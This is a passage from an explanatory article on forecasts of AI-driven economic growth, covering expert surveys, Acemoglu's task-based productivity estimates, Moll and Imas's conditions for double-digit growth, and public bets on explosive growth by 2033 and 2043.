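| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all futures | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
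| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group's median forecast was close to 30%, even fifteen or more years after AI became able to do most work as cheaply as humans. The economists' forecasts imply that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than it would otherwise be. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, AI could produce about the same gain by doing a third of tasks for free, even if none of the displaced workers found other work. Economists who accept the scenario as written must therefore expect firms to use far less AI than they could, or expect something else to cancel most of the benefit.

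In their written reasons, they most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and social unrest.

The survey has weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and kept 121 in the final sample, about 2.5%. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers used weighting to correct for this. Only two participants came from the group of well-known economists. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates, because the survey displayed them prominently.

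Other recent polls are harder to compare with a growth threshold. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 members within ten years, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. Of the chief economists polled by the World Economic Forum in August 2026, 69% expected meaningful productivity gains, according to Gulf News' *WEF survey*. Most economists would call an extra half a percentage point of growth a year "significant", so these answers are compatible with almost any view of explosive growth.

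### Whether they disagree about AI or about economies

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected forecasts from economists and AI insiders, concluded that the two groups disagree mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely.

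A later survey supports the same conclusion. Its respondents gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were little different. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that starting beliefs, more than beliefs about AI, may keep the two groups from agreeing even when they are paid to find common ground.

The 0.3% probably understates the importance of AI's abilities, because respondents could imagine very different AI systems under the same "rapid" scenario. The survey also had no scenario for AI far more capable than that. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which reduced the influence of the most extreme ones.

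Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by labour's share of costs and by the labour cost saved, counting only tasks worth automating. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 0.5–1.3 points a year.

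*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the same framework with experiments in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. It estimates a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. That is more than twenty-five times Acemoglu's figure, partly because it assumes that every task AI can help with is worth automating.

However, this formula cannot produce growth of 30% a year with any inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses a labour share of 0.57. At that share, free AI for every task would raise productivity by a one-time 57%, or 4.6% a year if spread over a decade. The formula leaves out the feedback that drives explosive growth in other models, where people spend the extra output on more AI workers. Better measurements of time saved cannot show whether that feedback will happen.

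### Positions and bets

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) share technologists' optimism about AI's abilities but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10–15 years. They regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They suggest thinking first about the level of income, which would double in 15 years at 4.7% annual growth and increase tenfold at 16.6%.

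They argue that double-digit growth requires five things together:

- Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap.
- There are buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The last condition seems too strong. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth passes 30% without any technical progress if AI workers are cheap enough. The first two are harder to dismiss, because many people may keep wanting services from other people, or goods that depend on scarce materials.

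The table compares these views with some of the higher predictions that Moll and Imas quote, and with two estimates from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, for total output | AI adds 1.25% in total over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | Wide adoption adds 7% over ten years |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year as a baseline |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could push growth to 10–15% a year |
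| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist on AI | 30% a year or more possible within the decade |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | The economy may double in a year during the 2030s |

Ege Erdil, co-author of the growth model above, has argued that large changes are possible but will take decades. In a debate about when American growth would first exceed 5% a year, his median estimate was around 2055–2060. Karger and colleagues report that he and Besiroglu also gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

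In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, American output per person would rise within a single year to at least 15% above its earlier peak. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%, so its members need not think it likely. They may well put the chance higher than 20%, because they would collect their winnings after a boom, when an extra dollar would be worth less to them.

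The economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett, who helped devise Epoch's Direct Approach, made a bet over a longer period, with the same threshold as Erdil and Besiroglu. Under *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan pays if world output passes 130% of its earlier peak by January 2043, and Barnett pays otherwise. The odds are again four to one, but the stakes are US shares, so the payment would grow if AI raised share prices.

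Settling a bet may not resolve the underlying argument. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures is more prosperous. Two forecasters could expect the same machines and the same improvement in people's lives, yet bet on opposite sides because they expect statisticians to measure the change differently.
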